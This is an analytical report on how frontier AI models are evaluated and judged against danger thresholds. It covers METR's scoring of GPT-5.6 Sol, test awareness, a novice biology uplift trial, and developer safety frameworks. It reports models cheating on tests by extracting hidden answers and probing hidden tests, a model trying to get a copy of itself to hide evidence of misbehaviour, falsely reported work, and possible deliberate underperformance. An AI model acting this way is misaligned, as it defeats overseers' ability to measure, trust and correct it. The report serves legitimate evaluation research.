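METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June 2026, shows how much a result can depend on the scoring rule. METR gives a model over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. It uses the results to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a person, not how long the model runs, as eWeek's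 *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains.

METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts an attempt to score better as cheating if the model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods the task forbids. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. On another, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to discover the hidden tests. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

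| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Counting a run as a failure when the model copies the answer seems fair, because the model hasn't done the task. But it might have been able to do the task honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut, in which case the estimate of 11.3 hours is too low. Counting the run as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the run avoids both mistakes but leaves METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

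How to score a model that bypasses the intended task should depend partly on the threat model. If the concern is that a model could do AI research alone, finding an answer key is poor evidence of that ability. But if the concern is cyberattacks, a model that exploits bugs in the test environment has demonstrated part of the dangerous skill, and recording only a failure would discard that evidence.

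The interval for METR's usual rule ends at 40 hours, well below both of the other estimates. It covers the uncertainty from having a limited number of tasks and runs, but not the larger uncertainty about how to score them. If METR had published only the first row, it would have met the usual standard for stating uncertainty and still badly misled its readers. It published all three rows and said that it considered none of the estimates a robust measurement.

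METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which together suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The conclusion may well be right, but it depends on the developer's own figures and an extrapolation because the outside measurement was inconclusive.

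Cheating also distorts comparisons between models. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes CheatBench, a benchmark from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, on which Grok had a 78% probability of cheating and Claude Opus 5.5 had an 11% probability. If two equally able models differed this much in honesty, METR's usual rule would make the more honest one look much more capable. Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's creators, says that an instruction such as "Do your own work" sometimes helps. METR also thinks that the wording of its prompts affects how often models cheat, so evaluators could prevent some of the distortion before they score anything. By November 2026 METR was reporting a more general problem, that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are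 improving rapidly*).

### Models that recognise a test

If a model can tell that it is being tested, its behaviour in the test may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Suspiciously tidy files or an obvious scoring program could reveal the test. Similarly, anyone who counts speeding drivers from a police car will get too low a number, because drivers slow down when they see the car.

A model that works out how evaluators will score it may distort the result in either direction. It may raise its score without having the ability they want to measure, or it may fail on purpose, for example because it has learned that models with dangerous abilities get extra restrictions. Deliberate failure is the greater threat when an evaluation is meant to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because a model that hides the ability produces the same result as one that lacks it. Repeating the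 test only adds more false evidence.

The evidence from 2026 is mostly about the first kind of distortion. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol showed "substantial situational awareness" (knowledge of its own circumstances) and reasoned about the evaluation environment. OpenAI told METR of internal incidents, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Mazeika describes models that know they are being monitored and have learned in training that evading the monitor is the most efficient way to get their reward. These reports show that models notice tests and sometimes exploit them, but METR did not report that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed anything on purpose.

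METR found one thing reassuring about the misbehaviour: the model was fairly open about it and OpenAI caught it, so OpenAI would probably also catch something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. METR adds that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. This is reasonable, but it makes a clean record hard to interpret, because the model could be either well behaved or good at hiding its misbehaviour. METR thinks that no ordinary test before release can distinguish the two. Doing so would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

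Evaluators can read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, as OpenAI let METR do. They can look for runs where the model mentions being tested and check whether its scores differ in those runs. This works only while models write down what influences them. METR praised OpenAI for not training its models on the content of that reasoning, because such training could teach them to conceal their intentions. Evaluators can also train a model directly on the task to make deliberate failure harder, but Open Philanthropy listed as an open question whether this works reliably.

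### 153 novices in a laboratory

The study with 153 participants that CSIS reports is the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work of this kind. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience and assigned them to two groups at random. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. ("LLM" stands for large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots.)

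For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received no protocols, chose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

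Four people with AI did so (5.2%), and five without it (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant (P = 0.759). On other measures the AI group did somewhat better. In cell culture 68.8% succeeded, against 55.3% without AI, and more of the AI group got through 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, the team combined the data from all the tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI modestly reducing the chance of success or more than doubling it.

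The trial was too small to reliably detect a doubling of the odds of success. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but hardly anyone in either group finished. Given the actual rates, Hong and colleagues calculate that they had about a 36% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

The same generation of models had done well on exams. OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had scored 87.7% on a set of doctoral-level science questions, where experts with doctorates scored 69.7%. Hong and colleagues note that leading models also outperformed experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, protocol development and troubleshooting. Novices, too, do better with AI on on-screen tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy on biology benchmarks from about 5% to over 17%, although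 it made no clear difference on a virology test with long written answers.

The gap between these results and the trial's shows that evaluators could not predict from a mid-2025 model's exam score whether novices using that model would finish the laboratory work. The exams had poor construct validity as a measure of how much a model helps novices. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) had written in *Reality Check* that the biggest weakness of benchmarks is arguably their failure to account for how people use and act on a model's answers, and the trial illustrates this weakness.

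What held the novices back is less clear. One popular explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing and can't easily get from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation. But cell culture, which experts had expected to depend heavily on tacit knowledge, was much easier than they thought. More than half of the participants without AI managed it. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may also have failed to notice wrong answers or to use the models well. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, for example. Yet the participants who used AI most did no better in cell culture than the rest.

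Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found a simpler problem: the models often gave wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments or the wrong way to assemble them. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. The trial's result may therefore not stay reassuring for long, because developers correct their models' mistakes with every release, whereas a lack of manual skill might hold novices back for years. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, add that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, and warn against relying on inexperience for protection.

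A developer therefore can't cite the trial to rule out help from a newer model. Hong and colleagues make the same point when they warn against treating their estimate as a worst case. Novices with a 2026 model might still fail, because they would have to turn better advice into finished work.

### What an uplift study must show

*Principles and Guidelines* sets out 33 requirements for randomised trials of AI, drawn largely from medicine, psychology and economics. They concern whether the study measured the right outcome, whether access to AI caused any difference it found, who the result applies to, whether there were enough data, and whether others can check the work. Nobody has tested whether following the list improves studies, and the paper presents it as a starting point for a standard.

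One useful test is to write the finding as a single sentence that names the people, the AI they had, the comparison, the period, the outcome and the size of the effect with its interval. For the study by Hong and colleagues, that sentence would be roughly, "Among novices near Boston, eight weeks' access to mid-2025 models, compared with the internet alone, multiplied the rate of completing the three core tasks by 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62." A developer that wants to write "our model does not help novices" would have to explain how that conclusion follows from such a finding.

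The trial meets many of the requirements. Its team registered the main outcome in advance, counted people who dropped out as failures, and checked whether participants without AI had used it anyway. Four had occasionally done so, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions. After the trial ended, the team lowered the threshold for success in virus production because it had supplied too little DNA for the original one. The team still didn't know who had used AI, so it couldn't have chosen the new threshold to favour either group. Hong and colleagues disclose, as the guidelines require, that the Frontier Model Forum was one of the two funders and had a seat on the advisory board that authorised publication. They also state that the funders had no authority over the design.

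The trial departed from the guidelines on one point by not keeping the model version fixed. Participants received GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when these came out during the trial. This makes it harder to tell which model had which effect, but it may have been justified, because real attackers would also switch to a better model when one appeared.

The guidelines' rule for statistical significance fits dangerous-capability evaluations less well. To prevent false discoveries, they recommend a threshold of P < 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI, instead of the usual 0.05. In dangerous-capability evaluations, missing a real effect can be the worse mistake, and a stricter threshold makes it more likely unless the study is larger. A study would need about 70% more participants to keep an 80% chance of detecting the same effect. A developer that adopted the stricter threshold without enlarging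 its study would find "no significant uplift" more often, and could still say that it had followed best practice.

A non-significant result doesn't show that there is no effect, so the guidelines suggest equivalence testing for studies that expect little or none. Researchers choose beforehand the largest effect they would consider harmless, and claim a negative result only if the whole interval lies below it. This puts the burden of proof on whoever claims a negative result, since a study that is too small will have a wide interval and fail. The invented developer's threshold was a doubling of the success rate. Hong and colleagues' interval for the three core tasks reaches 2.62, so the largest trial of its kind could not have ruled out danger from mid-2025 models by that threshold.

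## Who sets the danger thresholds and the pass marks

The invented developer's pass mark, a doubling of the success rate, is more definite than anything real safety frameworks contain for biology. Anthropic and OpenAI describe their biological thresholds in words and leave their own staff to decide which test results would meet them. Google DeepMind also writes its own thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels. The table shows who decides what under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*.

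| Decision | Anthropic, version 3.4 (8 July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (15 April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the thresholds | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose them, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI |
| Who chooses the tests | Anthropic's specialists, sometimes with outside firms | OpenAI's staff |
| Who sets the pass marks | Anthropic's specialists, test by test | OpenAI's staff |
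| Who makes the determination | The Responsible Scaling Officer for a new model; the chief executive and that officer for a periodic Risk Report | OpenAI's leadership, with advice from its internal Safety Advisory Group |
| Who may revise these | For thresholds, the people who write them; for tests and pass marks, the specialists | OpenAI |

The Responsible Scaling Officer is an Anthropic employee who runs the policy and decides how to interpret it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a separate body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic regularly describes the dangers of its models in a Risk Report. The report needs approval from the trust and the board only if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models.

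Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for AI research and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. Anthropic's own people decide whether a model has crossed that threshold, and they or the trust decide whether the omissions are serious enough to require a review. The trust can also ask for a review at other times.

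OpenAI has two levels, "High" and "Critical". A model is "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and it needs safeguards before release. A model that could open unprecedented routes to severe harm is "Critical" and also needs safeguards during development. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Constantin reported that by August the company was rewriting it.

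### From words to pass marks

Anthropic's threshold for known weapons, CB-1, covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophe. Suppose a model cuts the time novices need for a laboratory procedure from ten weeks to five, but does not increase the number who finish it. Whether this counts as significant help depends on whether the developer measures time or completion, and the threshold's wording permits either.

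Anthropic once tied its thresholds more closely to particular tests. In October 2024 it stopped specifying tests in advance and instead required its staff to argue, from all the evidence, that a model was far enough from each threshold. It explained that fixed tests might miss new dangers or indicate danger too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. It also dropped a rule that testing should leave a sixfold safety margin as models grew. Anthropic (2026) admits on its policy page that in one area it had not designed its tests to establish this margin, because its methods couldn't predict it with confidence.

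Individual tests still have marks. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for the public and has filters on risky biology and cybersecurity requests, while Claude Mythos 5 is for vetted partners and has the relevant filters lifted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair includes these results from automated tests relevant to CB-1.

| Test | Anthropic's mark for a notable result | Mythos 5 |
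|---|---|---|
| Planning how to acquire a virus, task 1 | Above 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Planning how to acquire a virus, task 2 | Above 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.56 |
| Designing DNA that evades suppliers' screening | Success for all 10 viruses on at least one screening method | 2 of 10 |

Mythos 5 reached two of the four marks. On task 1 it scored lower than its weaker predecessor, Mythos Preview, which had scored 0.81, so a strict rule based on that task would have rated the stronger model as safer. Anthropic looked at the answers, found that Mythos 5 wrote more briefly and skipped small steps that earn points, and disregarded the drop. This was sensible, but it means the classification didn't depend on the mark. Anthropic says it would have classified the model as CB-1 unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary.

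### Why developers "cannot rule out" a capability

Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as if it passed CB-1, without finding that the model could help a novice build a weapon. It wrote that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1. OpenAI's first verdict on Astra's cyber abilities, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), took the same form.

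Developers end up with such verdicts because they often can't prove that a model has a dangerous capability or that it lacks one. In biology, proving directly that a model has the capability would require somebody to make a weapon with its help. Ruling it out requires tests that the model fails, and the best models now pass many of the tests developers wrote for this purpose. In February 2026 Anthropic noted that ruling out its old AI research threshold had become harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought that Anthropic had been right to release that model but that its process was breaking down and could not be relied on for later models.

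A developer that already has the necessary safeguards loses little by assuming that a model has crossed a danger threshold, but the assumption is much more of a burden when the safeguards don't exist yet. Anthropic says that when the safeguards are in place, it may examine less closely whether a model has crossed a threshold, since less depends on the answer.

In such cases the verdict may depend on the burden of proof. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could keep a model on its basic protections only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. If the model needed the next set of protections, Anthropic had to confirm that it didn't need still more. Under the current version, Anthropic discusses whether it believes a model has crossed a threshold, so it could honestly answer no even if the model is very close to one.

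### CB-2 and the two statements about Mythos 5

A model reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it to design and deploy a new weapon from start to finish, when the team would otherwise have had to recruit a world-leading specialist. The weapon must have the potential to do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and people with recent doctorates from top programmes, and estimates that there are perhaps a few hundred such specialists worldwide.

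Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not reach CB-2. It also wrote that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Both statements can be true because a team can get a lot of help from a model and still need a specialist.

But the definition that makes them compatible was only two weeks old, because Anthropic had changed the threshold on 26 May. Under the April version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model reached the threshold if it could significantly help threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, which is very close to what Anthropic said Mythos 5 could do. The old threshold required less help than the new one but greater potential harm, from weapons that could do damage far beyond COVID-19, so an outsider can't be sure that Mythos 5 would have crossed it. Anthropic said it made the change because the new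 wording better tracks the threat that concerns it. That may well be true, but an outsider still can't tell whether Anthropic had already seen Mythos 5's results when it made the change.

The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from an exercise about protecting rice from an engineered fungus. Six teams, each made up of a PhD biologist and an AI specialist, had 16 hours to produce a plan using Mythos 5. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the microbiologists' teams beat all three plant-disease teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that such plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Anthropic concluded that access to the model might let generalists replace world-leading specialists on at least some tasks.

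That conclusion could be disputed, because every team had the model and so the exercise did not show how the generalists would have done without it. If the six teams had been ranked at random, generalists would have taken the top two places one time in five. Protecting a crop may also require different skills from designing a weapon. However, Anthropic had other evidence for the conclusion. Several experts who probed the model said it supplied work they would otherwise have sought from a specialist consultant.

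On the other side, Anthropic gave most weight to two weaknesses. Mythos 5 rarely suggested anything that reviewers considered new, and its strategic judgement was poor. For example, it carried out plans even after identifying flaws in them, and it underestimated how errors add up over a long project. In a separate trial, five teams of three used the model to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and every plan had critical gaps.

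A critic could accept all of this and still dispute that these weaknesses justify Anthropic's verdict. By definition, the team in question has well-trained scientists, who can discard the model's bad ideas and correct some of its mistakes. Anthropic also discounts the results because getting the best out of the model takes scientific expertise, AI expertise and repeated attempts, but a team with millions of dollars can pay for all of these. A new weapon also may not require a new idea. Anthropic says the model reliably recombined and extended published knowledge, which might be enough.

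Two further steps rest on judgements that an outsider can't check. Anthropic expects AI to do worse in real work than in well-defined tests. It knows this mostly from software engineering and believes it also holds for biological research. The trial with 153 novices supports that belief, though it used older models and much less skilled users, and it doesn't show how much worse to expect AI to do. The experts and the teams in the attack trial also generally used an earlier version of Mythos 5 without its refusals. That version still occasionally seemed prone to refuse or underperform, but Anthropic thinks this made no significant difference.

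Anthropic also could not test whether the model's biological designs would work, and it counts this as a reason to think the model has not reached CB-2. But the designs might turn out better or worse than they look, so the lack of testing is a gap in the evidence, not a weakness of the model.

The verdict is easiest to defend on the requirement that the team succeed from start to finish, because all five attack plans had critical gaps. It is harder to defend on whether the model can replace specialists, which Anthropic thinks may now be possible in a few areas. Anthropic called the judgement much less clear than for earlier models. In July it reached the same verdict, CB-1 but not CB-2, for Claude Opus 5.

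Anthropic took some precautions that would have been appropriate for a model that had reached the CB-2 threshold. It gave Fable 5 new filters on advanced biology and planned to give only vetted users access to Mythos 5's biological abilities. But it kept its existing security, and conceded that a determined and highly sophisticated state could have a significant chance of gaining access to those abilities, for instance by stealing the model. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt much stronger security for models that reach CB-2, but it doesn't bind itself to that recommendation. A verdict that CB-2 had been reached would not have forced Anthropic to comply, but Anthropic would have had to discuss in a Risk Report whether it was meeting its own standard.

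### A doubling that Anthropic measures itself

A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers for no more than five times what they cost. The threshold is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research, and seems likely to increase further. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if more computing power and better methods together bring a ninefold gain in a normal year, the doubled rate is 81-fold (9 × 9). Making researchers twice as productive might not be enough, because twice the research effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

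In July 2026 Anthropic added a second condition to the threshold. Progress already had to be double what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Now it must also be double the fastest sustained rate from before AI gave such help. Suppose models used to gain 10 points a year on some index, would now gain only 5 without AI's help, and actually gain 10. That would count as a doubling under the April wording, but under the July wording they would have to gain 20. Anthropic argues that a steady pace gives reason to expect that pace to continue, and it wants the threshold to detect the start of runaway acceleration. That is a reasonable aim, but AI could now account for half of all progress without a model reaching the threshold. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

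In June, under the earlier wording, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 was below the threshold. Its automated tests were no help, because the model had beaten the marks for top human performance on all but one of them. Anthropic relied most on its staff's experience of working with the model. In a sample of 886 everyday uses, it found 41 in which the model stated an unverified guess as fact and 16 in which it falsely reported work as done or checked. The examples convincingly show failures, but Anthropic used Claude to find them and gives no matching count for its human researchers.

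To look for acceleration, Anthropic used its own version of an index by the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Mythos 5 scored 161.3 and Mythos Preview 158.9, both above the older trend by similar amounts. Anthropic read this as a single jump followed by progress at the normal rate. That is plausible, but the 95% interval for Mythos 5, 157.3 to 165.4, is also consistent with some further acceleration. Anthropic also has internal measures of how much AI speeds up its research. It says they show much less than a doubling, but publishes only some of them, citing competition.

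METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, and said that a more confident assessment would require more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic. Anthropic correctly considers this consistent with its own decision. However, an outsider can't tell from testing the model whether research inside Anthropic has doubled in speed, because that requires the company's records.

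### How outside graders scored the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues from the non-profit SaferAI compared the safety frameworks of twelve companies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria and gave reasons for all 780 scores. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they govern the whole process.

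Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could improve a great deal just by copying each other's practices. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without giving measurable conditions for them. The graders also found it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit.

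The scores reflect what companies promised, not whether the promises were good or kept. The graders also chose their own standard, a risk management framework whose lead author was one of them. The regress therefore applies to the graders too, although readers who disagree with a score can at least see the reasons for it. The grading was done before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026.

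### Should developers set their own thresholds?

The obvious argument against letting developers judge their own models is commercial interest, since a developer that finds its model over a threshold may have to delay a product or pay for new protections. Developers can fairly reply that they do reach unwelcome conclusions, as Anthropic did on CB-1 without proof and OpenAI did when it placed Astra at "Critical". But the CB-1 decision called for protections that Anthropic had already built. A decision that requires protections a company lacks is a better test of its independence, and the CB-2 decision was closer to that.

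Another argument is that developers can change the rules under pressure. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced a rewrite. The company now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it no longer promises to follow those recommendations if other developers don't. For models past the AI research threshold, it promises to delay, if necessary, in two situations: when it has a clear lead over all its competitors, and when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong protections, which it must then match.

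Anthropic explained that if one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It said this had not yet happened but looked likely. A critic would answer that Anthropic dropped its promise just as it was about to become hard to keep. In Anthropic's defence, it gave its reasons publicly, remains free to pause, and must now admit in its Risk Reports when its models pose significant risks. Not every change loosened the policy. Anthropic believes that its new threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings covers several past models, whereas in February it still judged Claude Opus 4.6 to be below the most similar older threshold. Still, if competition makes it unwise for any one company to keep a strict threshold, that is a reason for somebody other than the competitors to set it.

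The argument for letting developers set the thresholds and pass marks is that they know their models best. They see them during training, can test versions that don't refuse requests, and watch their own staff use them for weeks. The usual reply is that this knowledge makes developers a good source of evidence but not good judges of it. A developer could give its evidence to an outside body and let that body decide. The outside body would need much more than METR received for Mythos 5, which was access to the model and a small amount of additional information.

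Developers can also change their policies faster than a public authority could. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between late February and early July 2026, a pace an authority would struggle to match. But speed matters more for tests than for thresholds. Staff could replace an outdated test within days, while the threshold stayed fixed until the next model so that nobody could change the threshold after seeing the results. The drawback is that a badly worded threshold would stay in force a little longer.

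Finally, nobody else is ready to do the job. Anthropic points out that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for reviewing reports like its own. It thinks third parties should eventually decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. It suggests that auditors or standards bodies could review such arguments voluntarily in the meantime. The reviewers would need an agreed standard.

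## Who writes the shared standards for evaluations

An outside reviewer needs criteria for judging an evaluation. Developers, governments and researchers have all published documents that might provide them, and several of these documents use the word "standard". But developers are not required to follow anything the three most prominent bodies have issued, and much of that material covers simpler tests than the ones behind hard decisions such as Anthropic's CB-2 verdict on Mythos 5.

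### What makes something a standard

In the strict sense, a standard is a requirement that people have agreed on through an open and accountable process. A rule is a requirement if an evaluation can fail it. "Use at least two graders" is a requirement, but "consider using two graders" isn't, because an evaluator who considers it and then uses one has complied. The process is open if outsiders can read the drafts and object to them, and accountable if the public knows who decides and those people have to answer objections.

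Two University of Michigan researchers, Abdu and Jacobs (2026), point out in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that most standards are voluntary and work only if the people who adopt them regard them as legitimate. Standards bodies earn that legitimacy in different ways. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has strict voting procedures, rules for balancing the groups represented, and policies for handling opposing views. The Internet Engineering Task Force requires only "rough consensus". Around the 1980s, small consortia of private firms also began to write standards, and they worked faster because they consulted fewer people with different interests.

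RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) compiles practices that may make evaluations of general-purpose AI more valid and easier to reproduce. It draws on fields such as psychology and biology and covers uplift studies as well as benchmarks. Evaluators can learn a lot from it, but its suggestions are not a standard that an evaluation can pass or fail.

A technical format fixes how people record results. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes a shared file format for evaluation results as a "community-driven benchmarking standard". The format grew out of a 2024 workshop. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) show why one is needed in *Evaluation Cards*. They collected over 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the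 score. When several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in about half the cases. A common format makes such gaps visible but doesn't improve the test. Reuel and colleagues call their scheme a "permissive reporting standard", which lets evaluators leave fields blank.

A test can also come to be called a standard because it is widely used. In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses, developed with NIST's AI centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale ran about 30 leading models on it and that the best were roughly 67% accurate. That figure doesn't show whether a model is dangerous. DualChem could become the usual chemistry test without anyone agreeing on what score should worry a developer.

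If a developer ran DualChem, followed RAND's suggestions and published the results in a shared format, its report would appear to comply with three standards, even though the developer had met no agreed requirement.

### Authority without agreement

Abdu and Jacobs think this confusion is useful to AI companies. In other industries, they argue, people first agree on a standard and then test whether a product meets it. The US road safety agency, for example, crashes cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets national standards, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In AI the tests came first, and companies and officials talk about them as if people had already agreed on a standard.

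The argument continues roughly as follows. Policymakers trust standards because experts write them and the affected groups have had a say. Describing evaluations in the same language leads policymakers to trust them too, although their makers often design them alone and with little concern for conflicts of interest. The makers then start to look like qualified standard-setters. As a result, authority moves from regulators to evaluators, and from specialists in fields such as consumer protection to AI specialists. Because nobody has agreed which evaluation suits which purpose, a company can also choose the ones that make it look good.

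One of their examples is the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that makes AI benchmarks. It wrote that the nation that sets AI measurement standards has significant influence over AI worldwide, and called benchmarks "both technical tools and diplomatic levers". Abdu and Jacobs reasonably object that publishing a benchmark is different from setting a standard.

Their evidence, however, is mostly about how people talk, and some of it can be read another way. They quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, telling the US Senate that the science of testing AI was in its infancy and that measurement needed funding. They take this as a case for delaying regulation, but in the passage they quote, Amodei asks for money to make a testing regime effective, not for a delay. They also don't show that a regulator has mistaken an evaluation for a standard and acted on the mistake.

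The criticism that AI specialists displace other experts also applies only partly to dangerous-capability evaluations. Developers do bring in biologists, as Anthropic did for Mythos 5. But the biologists supply evidence and opinions, while Anthropic's own staff decide how much evidence is enough.

Abdu and Jacobs don't think making evaluations more like standards would solve the problem, since it might only strengthen authority that evaluations haven't earned. But they do want proper standards to be part of how governments control AI. These positions are compatible because Abdu and Jacobs want standards to be agreed on before evaluations, with domain experts and the public represented in the process.

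### Three bodies and what they have issued

The table compares the bodies whose documents a reviewer would most likely reach for.

| Body | Who sits in it | How it settles a text | What it has issued on evaluations | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | AI developers | Draws on its members' practice | Reports on capability tests, biological thresholds and cyber risks | None |
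| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Government bodies from nine countries and the EU | Consensus among members, who also meet industry | A best-practice document on automated evaluations (July 2026) | None |
| NIST and its AI centre | US government staff | NIST drafts and invites public comment | Drafts on benchmark tests, misuse and uplift, and a report on statistics | None; its practices are voluntary |

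The Frontier Model Forum most resembles the private consortia of the 1980s. Its reports are informative, and in them it often admits what developers don't know. But the reports are weak as standards because they mainly describe what the members already do. If every member ran uplift studies that were too small, an accurate account of current practice would include those small studies. The reports reflect real expert agreement, but only among the companies whose models are being tested.

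The International Network has no such conflict of interest. It began in November 2024 as a group of government AI safety institutes, and has since changed its name and now focuses on the science of evaluation. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is coordinating it in 2026. In July, members met developers and civil society organisations in Seoul as the Network completed its first guidance document, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

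*Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is for third-party evaluators who run existing tests that software or another AI model grades automatically. It does not cover how to build a test or interpret its results. It also leaves out expert assessments, uplift studies, and tests of safeguards, of how models tend to behave, and of agents (models that use tools and act over many steps).

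The Network's document therefore largely excludes the dangerous-capability evaluations that matter most. North and South, the two invented laboratories, were testing agents. The trial with 153 novices was an uplift study. Anthropic's CB-2 verdict depended on expert opinion, teams working with the model, and a great deal of interpretation. The Network says many of its practices also apply to agents, and it refers readers to other sources for the rest, including RAND for uplift studies. But the document would give almost no help to a reviewer checking whether Anthropic reached the right verdict on Mythos 5.

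For the tests it does cover, the Network tells evaluators to check an automated grader against human judgements, to keep full records of each run, and to read them for signs that the model cheated or misunderstood the task. It also tells them to report any mention in a model's output that it is being tested, and not to treat the absence of such a mention as proof that the model hasn't detected the test.

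The Network's most detailed rule concerns elicitation. Evaluators who adjust their prompts should do so on different questions from the ones they use for the final score, so that prompts that happen to fit particular questions can't inflate it. The Network counts failure to do this among the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests exploring with 2 to 5 questions, tuning on 70–80% of the questions and reporting on the remaining 20–30%. For a benchmark of 100 questions, that could mean 5, 70 and 25.

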